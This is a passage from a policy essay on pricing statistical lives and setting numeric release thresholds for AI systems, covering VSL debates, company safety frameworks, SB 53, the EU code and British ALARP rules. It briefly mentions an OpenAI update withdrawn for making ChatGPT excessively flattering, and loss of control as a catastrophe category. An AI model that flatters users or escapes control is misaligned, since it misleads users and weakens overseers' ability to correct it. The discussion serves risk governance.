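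The lower values make sense when a poor country's government is deciding how to spend its own citizens' money, because those citizens may need food or schools more than a slightly safer road. That reason doesn't apply when a rich company would pay for the fix. Little and MacLennan also warn that much of the evidence comes from high-income countries and should be used with extra care elsewhere. Using one value for every user of a global product is simpler and fairer.

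### The complaint that statistical people are real

Heinzerling objects to this because the people who die are as real as anyone whose name we know. Officials would never announce that a particular woman's life was worth less than the price of a filter, but calling her death "statistical" lets them make the same judgment without embarrassment.

Economists have two main replies. The first is that the VSL is, as Hubbell and Krupnick put it, "emphatically not the value of a human life" and only measures what people would pay to lower their risk a little. This is accurate, but it doesn't fully answer Heinzerling. Even if every user valued avoiding the risk at $141, one of them still dies. The calculation doesn't give that person's family any of the $14.1 million, so it can't show that the developer owes them nothing.

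The second reply is that nobody can avoid trading money against lives. A developer that turns down the human reviewers has decided not to spend $90 million to avert a death, whether or not it has written down a limit. The same $180 million, spent on measures that cost $3 million per death averted, could save 60 equally real people instead of two. This argument is powerful for a hospital or road agency with a fixed safety budget, but much weaker for a company that will spend the money on advertising. Before using this argument, a developer should be able to say which other safety measures the savings will pay for.

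### When a regulator stops pricing health

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, the tiny specks in soot and other pollution that damage the lungs and heart. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines. EPA (2026) argues that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly criticizes the shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average value per ton, which ignores where the pollution goes and how many people breathe it. The agency will keep quantifying emissions. It says it will resume valuing the health effects once it is confident enough in its models, and will seek peer review for new methods.

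EPA estimated that the turbine rule would save industry $34 million to $87 million over eight years. It gave the change in nitrogen oxides in tons and described the illnesses in words, without estimating how many people would get sick or die. Reilly (2026) reports in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* that the stricter version proposed in 2024 had come with an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits.

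Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. They also point out that the EPA still gives costs in dollars, though those are uncertain too. They describe the agency as no longer quantifying health benefits at all, but the turbine analysis still quantifies emissions, though not deaths and illnesses. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argues in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. Janet McCabe, a former deputy head of the agency, told the journalist Umair Irfan that neither the cost estimates nor the benefit estimates were ever perfect.

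The agency denies that it is ignoring health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," a spokesperson told ABC News (2026). The change may also matter less in court than the headlines suggested. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that the Clean Air Act mostly bases its standards on health or available technology, and that the Supreme Court has barred the EPA from considering costs when it sets national air quality limits. In June 2026 a federal appeals court left the 2024 limit on fine particles in force (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). The agency had asked the court to strike it down, partly because its previous leaders hadn't considered the costs to business.

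A range of dollar values would show the doubt that, as the EPA points out, a single figure can hide. In *The Green Book* (2026), which guides British government decisions, HM Treasury tells officials to put a money value on an effect if they can, to give a number if they can't, and to describe it in words alone if the evidence supports neither. An AI developer that distrusts the VSL can still publish how many people it expects to harm. Reporting only the number of unsafe replies isn't enough because, like tons of pollution, it doesn't show how many people are harmed.

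### Lives lost by waiting

If a system also saves lives, delaying its release can lead to deaths too. Suppose a medical chatbot would save 300 lives and cause 100 deaths a year, and six more months of work would cut the deaths to 40 a year. A six-month delay would prevent 50 deaths but lose the 150 lives the chatbot would have saved in that time, for a net loss of 100 lives.

The case for waiting depends on whether the developer could do the same work after release. If it could, releasing now saves 100 more people on balance, because the improved version arrives at the same time either way. If it couldn't, waiting saves an extra 60 people a year once the model is released, which makes up for those 100 lives after 20 months. Delay therefore makes most sense for releases that a developer can't correct, such as publishing a model's weights.

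The best-known calculation of this kind is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. It compares allowing automated cars on American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the earlier release saved more lives in every scenario tested, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

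The initial 10% advantage can't account for most of those lives. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated cars take over a tenth of the driving, making that tenth 10% safer saves only 400 people a year. The large totals depend on how fast the cars spread and improve after release. A developer that applies the argument to a chatbot has to show that early release would speed up improvement, and that it can measure a 10% advantage. For cars, the question now looks dated, since Waymo's published injury record is far more than 10% better than that of human drivers.

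The RAND argument also fits the ex ante view, as long as automated cars lower everyone's risk of dying on the road. It doesn't fit if the cars are worse than humans at noticing, say, people in wheelchairs, because then their risk goes up even though the average risk falls.

Some people will still object that killing a pedestrian is worse than failing to prevent someone else's accident. The law broadly reflects this view, because a company that delays a safer car isn't usually liable for the crashes the car might have prevented. This can make a developer too cautious, but it should still have to support its estimate of lives saved with evidence as good as it demands for the harms.

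### What to spend on preventing extinction

The economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to a much larger danger in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of national income a year. Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most versions of his fuller model, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year, even if future generations count for nothing.

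A 1% risk spread over twenty years is one in 2,000 a year, which is well within EPA's usual range for the VSL, although 1% in a single year would be ten times the top of that range. The VSL can therefore be applied to a risk of this size, but it is based on deaths that leave everyone else alive. People may care much more about a risk that would also kill their children and end their society, in which case the calculation sets the value too low.

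The result depends far more on how well the spending works. The 5% figure assumes the spending would remove the whole risk. If it would remove only a tenth, the most it would be worth spending is about 0.5% of national income, and if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, even that would be wasted. The fuller model includes the effectiveness of spending as one of its main variables, but there is little data for estimating it. The size of the risk is also a matter of expert opinion, whereas a developer can measure a chatbot's failure rate.

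### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the harm from delaying superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you, because everyone now alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure aging.

In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, which has probability *p*, everyone dies at once. Launching gives a longer expected life than never launching as long as

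(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 97%

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, and hardly anyone has to choose between just those two. Consider instead waiting one year, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from *p* to *q*. If *m* is a person's chance of dying during that year, waiting improves their prospects when

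(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, so *p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *q*)

This ignores the value of the year itself, which would slightly favor waiting. The length of life after a successful launch does not affect the result. The table shows how much a year of safety work would have to lower the risk if the final risk were 20%.

| Person's chance of dying during the year | Cut in risk needed to make waiting worthwhile |
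|---|---|
| 0.1% (a healthy young adult) | 0.08 percentage points |
| 0.75% (roughly the world average) | 0.6 percentage points |
| 10% (a very old person) | 8 percentage points |

For the average person, then, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20.6% to 20%. Someone can accept Bostrom's simplest model and still favor waiting as long as safety research keeps lowering the risk by that much each year. Bostrom's more detailed models include safety progress, and in many of them the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The best length for the pause depends on how much safer each extra month makes the launch, which nobody has measured.

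The other crucial assumption is that only people alive today count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom included the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the later one is deliberately limited to what would be best for existing people. But anyone who gives future people even a little weight should be willing to accept much longer delays than those in the table.

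Even among people alive today, no single launch date is best for everyone. Launching early would give a dying 90-year-old a chance at a much longer life, but it would expose a healthy 20-year-old to a risk that a few more years of work might have removed. The 20-year-old would have no way to opt out, unlike a chatbot user, who can stop using the chatbot if they think the risk isn't worth it.

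## What current company frameworks and laws count

AI companies decide whether to release their most capable models mainly by assessing whether a model could help someone cause one of a short list of disasters. None of the main frameworks limits how many people a release can be expected to harm. The newer American laws count deaths only when many come from one event, and the European code sets no numerical threshold. A chatbot can therefore injure any number of people one at a time and still satisfy nearly all of these rules.

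### Capabilities that trigger a threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that have published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities and the safeguards a company should have before it releases a model with one of them.

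The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

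The footnote doesn't require the thousands to die together, so a very popular chatbot could cause that many deaths one user at a time. But OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Steady harm from bad advice would probably fail the last two tests. People could already find bad medical advice online in 2021, and if deaths built up over months, the company would have time to fix the model, though it couldn't undo the earlier deaths. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the framework covers only specific, named threats that pass all five tests.

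OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. "Critical" is the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI had to judge what Astra could do, but it didn't have to estimate how many attacks would follow or how many people they would hurt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework, so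 its definitions may change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also starts from what models can do. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The closest the policy comes to a casualty figure is a footnote to that threshold, which refers to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Elsewhere Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for things like existential threats, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

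Anthropic's policy goes further toward measuring risk than OpenAI's framework. In regular risk reports, Anthropic must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't require an estimate of how many people will be harmed. Without at least a rough estimate, it is hard to see how an outsider could check a judgment that benefits exceed risks.

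Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but it does not quantify "severe". Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* starts from outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and Meta assesses whether the model would uniquely enable them. One of these outcomes is widespread economic damage from scams, which shows that a framework can add up harm across many separate victims, although Meta applies this to money and sets no figure.

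Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues think a company should express this as a probability and a severity. Without such a definition, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has lowered its standards. Several of the frameworks have changed since then, but the versions described here still don't give a number for acceptable risk.

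For the worst dangers, there is good reason to measure a model's capabilities instead of estimating the risk directly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. Nobody has a failure rate for engineered pandemics, but a developer can test whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory and use the result as an imperfect proxy for the risk.

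This reason doesn't apply to everyday injuries, because unsafe replies are common enough to count directly and a model's capability is a poor guide to the harm they do. A more capable model may recommend fewer wrong doses per thousand answers and still hurt more people, because more people trust it.

### What the laws define as catastrophe

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, according to Anthropic, to release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying powerful new models. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

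The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The table compares the European definitions with OpenAI's.

| Rule | People killed or seriously injured | Must it be a single incident? | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
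| SB 53 | More than 50 | Yes | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, escape from control |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | No | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies |

(Both American laws also count property damage, from $1 billion.)

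New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act seems to use California's definition. If so, New York lowered the threshold from 100 victims to just over 50 but excluded deaths that happen separately, which the original wording could have covered if one of the listed dangers caused them.

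OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European code, sets the threshold at "greater than 50 fatalities" from "a single incident". SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI introduces its figure with the word "including", so it may not have meant to narrow the definition. But an incident that left 60 people permanently disabled and killed nobody would meet the numerical threshold in SB 53 and not the one in OpenAI's framework.

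The European definition most easily includes everyday harm. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can involve negative effects on public health that spread at scale. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to millions might qualify, as long as the danger came from the model's advanced capabilities. In practice, companies concentrate on the four risks that the code names: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's document covers the same four and sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of three of the risks, but the document contains no estimates.

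### Sixty deaths, together or one at a time

Suppose a company has two systems. The first is an agent that a criminal could use to attack the controls of a chemical plant, where one attack would kill 60 people. The second is a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, and 60 of its users die over a year in 60 different towns.

SB 53 covers the attack on the plant, because more than 50 people would die in a single unsupervised cyberattack. It doesn't cover the chatbot, and still wouldn't if the chatbot killed 6,000 people. Yet if the attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a year, its expected toll is 0.06 deaths, compared with 60 for the chatbot. A court might decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance isn't the "foreseeable and material" risk the law requires, but the definition sets no minimum probability.

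Deleting the words "single incident" wouldn't be enough to include the chatbot, because bad medical advice isn't help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. If all 60 users followed the same wrong answer at the same music festival on the same night, that would look like one incident, but it still wouldn't count. The list of dangers excludes most everyday harm, however many people it affects.

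It's also unclear when several deaths count as one incident. If a faulty update caused a model to give hundreds of people the same lethal answer over a weekend, a lawyer could count the update as one event or each conversation as a separate one. The same difficulty arises in criminal law when deciding how much activity to judge at once.

The thresholds are lower once somebody has been hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control that kills or injures one person is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must normally report within 15 days. In the EU, one death that a model directly or indirectly leads to can be a "serious incident". Individual victims therefore count under the European rules after a release, but not in the decision to release.

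The chatbot's victims must therefore rely mostly on negligence and product liability law. Anthropic seems content with this division. It argues in a June 2026 policy proposal that a federal law on catastrophic risk shouldn't displace claims under state statutes or common law.

### Whether AI rules reverse the usual pattern

In most fields, people usually get less protection from unlikely disasters than from predictable causes of death, even when the expected number of deaths is the same, according to the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the philosopher Nicholas Evans and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2016) calls deaths predictable when we can forecast their number fairly accurately, as with next year's road deaths. Other deaths depend on an unlikely event, such as a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic,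 so probably nobody will die but a great many people might. The paper argues that there is no ethical reason to protect people less from the second kind.

Part of their explanation is that common methods tend to underestimate small probabilities, and it is tempting to treat the risk of an accident that has never happened as zero. Another part is that companies have a rational incentive to ignore disasters they couldn't pay for. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a one-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the same firm predictably killed seven people a year, with each death valued at about $14 million, the expected cost would also be around $100 million,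 but a court could make the firm pay all of it.

On paper, the AI frameworks reverse this pattern. A possible pandemic gets a published threshold, a senior committee and sometimes a halt to development, while a steady toll among users gets none of these. But a long procedure doesn't guarantee strong protection, and nobody has published how much the companies spend per death averted on each kind of harm. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt also proposed regulation and compulsory insurance to make up for the missing incentive. SB 53 can be seen as a correction of that kind, filling a gap that lawsuits leave, and this is probably the best defense of the single-incident rule.

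But the defense depends on somebody counting the predictable deaths. Road deaths get attention because the police record each one and governments publish the total. No such total exists for deaths involving chatbots. A family may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and any estimate of the toll is still very rough. These deaths can therefore be too scattered for the catastrophe rules to cover and too poorly measured to get the protection that predictable deaths usually receive.

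To explain their focus on catastrophe, Google DeepMind (2025) says that its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", and OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they warrant. A calculation of expected deaths can support this focus. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing ten million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, as many as a chatbot that reliably kills 100. Companies also have less chance to learn from disasters. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries became safer by studying their accidents, which won't work if the first accident is irreversible or global.

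Raman and colleagues reply that a narrow focus on misuse of advanced capabilities sidelines harm from current models. They think the most probable dangers, including large-scale discrimination and job losses, come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields. Neither they nor the companies show which kind of harm is larger. The severity of disasters is a good reason to have a separate, stricter process for them, but it doesn't justify leaving all other harm without a limit, particularly since everyday failures are the ones developers can measure.

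### Where everyday harm goes instead

Each company leaves everyday harm to other policies and practices. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's wider responsibility practices. Persuasion is an intermediate case at OpenAI. The company handles it outside the Preparedness Framework, through guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

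A usage policy mostly lists what customers may not do. It gives a company grounds to ban someone who uses a chatbot to harass an ex-partner. It does much less for a patient who asks a sensible question and gets the wrong dose in reply, because the patient hasn't broken any rule.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, deal with this kind of failure more directly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, forecasts the share of replies on mental health that will be unacceptable. But a forecast of 0.02% isn't a threshold unless the company has said what figure would have stopped the release. OpenAI moved some way toward setting such thresholds in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It announced that problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could block a launch from then on, even if other measurements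 looked good, but it didn't say what level of each problem would do so.

### Treating a reply as a policy

The clearest reasoning about unknown victims appears in instructions to the models. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, notes that Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it. It therefore suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best across all of them. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It considers other requests fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer does little damage or a lot of good.

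Suppose a fraction *q* of senders would misuse an answer, each misuser causes an average of *h* in extra harm, and each of the other senders gains an average of *b*. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *h*

If *q* is one in a million, refusing is better only when *h* is more than about a million times *b*. The harm from a biological weapon can easily be that large. If the answer gave the one misuser in a million an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people, it would cause 100 expected deaths per million messages, which would outweigh the library time saved for the other 999,999 people. By contrast, even if 600 of every 1,000 people who asked how to pick a cheap padlock were thieves, the answer would add little harm, because thieves can already open the lock faster with bolt cutters.

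This is close to an expected toll calculated for a single reply. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what is freely available, which amounts to subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway. Claude should also consider how vulnerable the people involved are and whether those at risk have consented, which goes beyond adding up harms and benefits. A contractualist would also ask about consent, which the release frameworks never mention in connection with users.

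The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec reach similar results with less explicit arithmetic. They generally have the model assume good intentions but prohibit detailed help with things like weapons of mass destruction, whoever is asking. This blanket refusal is also a policy toward every possible sender, but OpenAI has set it in advance, so the model doesn't have to imagine the range of people who might send a request.

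Both approaches address requests that some people would misuse, which limits their use for most of the injuries discussed so far. A model can at least recognize a request for a weapon, but when a chatbot gives a wrong dose by mistake, it has usually treated the answer as correct, so imagining a million people asking the same question wouldn't make it refuse. It would need the error rate for such questions and the number of people who act on the answers, and it can't get either from one conversation. The developer can measure the error rate and could study how many people act on the answers, but none of these documents requires it to combine the two before a release.

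## Setting a release threshold in numbers

Company frameworks and AI laws put almost no limit on everyday injuries, so a developer that wants a limit has to choose its own. One number won't be enough, so a good threshold combines a cap on the risk to the group at greatest risk, a duty to take every precaution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a level of total expected harm at which the developer must review the release.

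A cap on individual risk, a duty to take worthwhile precautions, and a limit on total deaths would each allow something terrible on its own. With a billion users, capping each person's yearly risk of death at one in a million would allow 1,000 deaths a year. The duty to take worthwhile precautions could leave ten people facing near-certain death because protecting them cost too much. Under the limit on total deaths, those ten deaths would count the same as ten deaths spread over a billion users.

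### Step 1: Choose the unit

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who each have 100 conversations with it a year. It causes 20 deaths a year, all among the 100,000 users who ask it about a particular heart drug. The table gives its death rate in four units and, for each, a change that would improve the figure without making anyone safer.

| Unit | Result | How to improve the figure and save nobody |
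|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | 1 in 500 million | Split long conversations into short ones |
| Per user per year | 1 in 5 million | Sign up people who never ask about medicine |
| Per exposed person per year | 1 in 5,000 | Define "exposed" more broadly |
| Total per year | 20 deaths | Lose users to an equally dangerous competitor |

British regulators would regard a yearly risk of one in 5 million as broadly acceptable, but one in 5,000 is twice the highest risk they would normally tolerate for the public.

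The developer should state its cap as a risk per exposed person per year, because that is the risk each person bears. It should state the review point as a yearly total. Rates per conversation are still useful to engineers, who can measure them every day, but the developer should derive targets for those rates from the cap.

### Step 2: Cap the risk to the worst-placed group

The best-known figures for such a cap come from Britain's *tolerability of risk* scheme. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published it for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to other hazards.

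The scheme has three regions. At the top, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances such as a rescue. At the bottom, it is broadly acceptable, and regulators usually ask for nothing more. Between the two, people will tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE describes the top region as mainly a test of equity and the other two as mainly a test of utility. The scheme is a workable compromise between the contractualist and utilitarian views.

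The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now supervises British nuclear sites. Its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) has similar figures for radiation accidents.

| Chance per year of | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker dying because of the job (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A member of the public dying from a risk imposed on them (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
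| A given person, on or off the site, dying from a radiation accident (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents at one site killing 100 or more people (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

(All of these cover deaths only, so a developer needs a separate figure for serious injuries.)

An AI developer shouldn't simply copy the upper limits. HSE set them for the activities that are hardest to control, and says they rarely constrain industries in practice because most do much better. Even in the group of industries that includes farming and forestry, but not sea fishing, only about one worker in 13,000 was killed at work in 1999–2000. The limits also vary between industries. For major industrial sites, HSE proposed limiting the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people to one in 5,000 a year. The nuclear limit is 20 times stricter for an accident twice as large.

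HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants is a closer match for a release decision. HSE advises against most significant developments where a resident's risk of death would be more than one in 100,000 a year, and applies different criteria to schools and hospitals. It can be strict because turning down a plan costs much less than altering homes and factories that already exist. Holding back an AI system that nobody uses yet also costs much less than changing one already in use, so one in 100,000 seems a more sensible cap for a first release than one in 10,000.

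HSE measures the risk to *hypothetical persons*, imaginary people with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear plant, they might include a child who never leaves the nearest house and someone who eats as much local produce as anyone plausibly could. For a chatbot, they might include a heart patient who follows its advice on every dose and has nobody to check it with.

Evaluators can then turn the cap into a failure rate they can test. Suppose the heart patient asks 20 questions a year about the drug and one unsafe answer in a thousand is fatal. A cap of one in 100,000 then allows one unsafe answer in 2,000. Evaluators could show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets this limit if it answers 6,000 representative questions without a failure. The chatbot in Step 1 would fail, since its death rate implies one unsafe answer in 100, which is 20 times the limit. The test is cheap to run,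 but the limit depends on the guess about how many unsafe answers are fatal. If one in a hundred is fatal, evaluators need 60,000 answers without a failure.

### Step 3: Decide how much to spend on precautions

A system that meets the cap may still be more dangerous than it needs to be. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* boils the British duty down to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that? The only good answer to the second is that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In numbers, the company must take a precaution unless

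*C* > *F* × *V* × *D*

where *C* is the cost, *D* is the expected number of deaths averted, *V* is the value of a statistical life (VSL) and *F* is the disproportion factor. A plain cost-benefit test sets *F* to 1. The law doesn't fix *F* for ALARP, but John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested figures at the Sizewell B inquiry. For workers, he suggested a factor of up to 3. For the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high.

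The factor can change the decision. The human reviewers in the earlier example cost $90 million for each extra death they averted. With a VSL of $14.1 million, the limit under the plain test is $14.1 million per death averted. A factor of 2 raises the limit to $28.2 million, which is still too low to justify the reviewers. A factor of 10 raises it to $141 million, so the developer would have to hire them. The developer might therefore pay for reviewers to check answers to the heart patients, who are in the most danger, without extending the service to everyone.

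A developer should be careful about applying British factors to the American value of preventing a death. The British value is only about $3 million, so ten times that is about $30 million, close to twice the American value. Multiplying the American value by ten sets a much stricter standard than regulators in either country use. That may be the right choice, but the developer should make it deliberately.

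ALARP also differs from cost-benefit analysis in ways that don't depend on the factor. ONR expects companies to start from established good practice and won't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument. It lets a company count lost profit as a cost but ignores whether the company can afford the precaution. It also keeps ALARP separate from the cap, so a risk can be unacceptable even after the company has done everything practicable to reduce it.

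A good reason for a factor above 1 is that the company doing the calculation also pays for the precaution, so it is likely to overstate the cost and understate the harm. The factor partly corrects for this. The idea of such a factor goes back to a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the Court of Appeal's view that cost should count for less as the risk increases.

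The factor has powerful critics. A 2011 Supreme Court judgment, quoted in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, complained that regulators often overlook the cost of delay. In November 2025 it proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm had suggested almost the same wording. The government decided to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September 2026.

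American regulators are having a similar argument. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". One radiation specialist said the rule had pushed companies into ever stricter measures without making clear what "reasonable" meant. An AI developer can avoid much of that trouble by choosing *F* and *V* before it knows which precautions they will require. It should count lives lost to delay, where it has evidence of them, as harm done by the precaution.

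### Step 4: Set a toll that triggers a review

One objection to limiting total harm is that a system could exceed the limit just because it has many users. Suppose two companies offer identical chatbots, one to ten million people and the other to a billion. A limit of five deaths a year might stop only the larger company, even though its users are just as safe. Its chatbot probably also does a hundred times as much good, and people who could no longer use it might switch to something worse.

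This is a convincing objection to a fixed ceiling. But the toll can trigger a review instead of a ban. As the earlier $5 million software fix showed, a precaution with a fixed cost can become worth buying simply because a system gains users. If it costs *C* and lowers each user's yearly risk of death by *d*, that happens when the number of users reaches

*N* = *C* / (*F* × *V* × *d*)

At a VSL of $14.1 million, that fix, which removes a one-in-100-million risk, passes the plain test at about 35 million users, or about 18 million with a factor of 2. The review should therefore repeat the calculation for every precaution the developer has declined, using the new number of users. If none of them is now worth taking and the benefits still justify the harm, the system can keep growing.

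A developer could first review a system when it is expected to cause one death a year, and review it again each time that number doubles. If the number rose from one to a hundred, the system would get seven reviews, four of them before the number reached ten.

Regulators already consider total harm alongside individual risk. HSE accepts that society may reject a risk that is low on average because of the total harm it could cause across the population. The UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* has the regulator consider both individual and societal risk from rocket launches. A trigger that applies to one company at a time leaves a gap, since a hundred small developers could each stay below it while together causing as many deaths as one large developer. Only someone who can see all their figures, such as a regulator, can address this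 gap.

### Step 5: Choose a baseline

The toll in these calculations should be the harm that wouldn't have happened without the system, so the developer has to decide what would have happened instead. A chatbot's bad medical advice adds little risk if its users would have got the same advice from another chatbot, but a lot if they would have called a pharmacist. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case. There are several to choose from:

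- What users would do without any AI system. This gives the fullest account of the harm but is hard to estimate once everyone uses AI.
- The tools available on a fixed date, such as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework. This doesn't move, but it gets less realistic every year.
- Competitors' current systems. This shows whether holding back one product would protect anybody. But if every company uses it, they can all become more dangerous together.
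- The developer's own previous model. This is easy to measure and good for catching new faults.

The previous model is a poor baseline for a release threshold, because small increases compound. If a company lets each new model be up to 10% more dangerous than the last and releases one every two months, then after two years and twelve releases the risk could be 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times what it was at the start. Deaths could rise from 20 a year to 63 even though every release met the threshold.

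Comparing failure rates instead of total harm can also hide an increase in harm. If a new model gives unsafe answers as often as the old one but leads twice as many people to ask about their medicines, total harm doubles even though the marginal risk per answer is zero.

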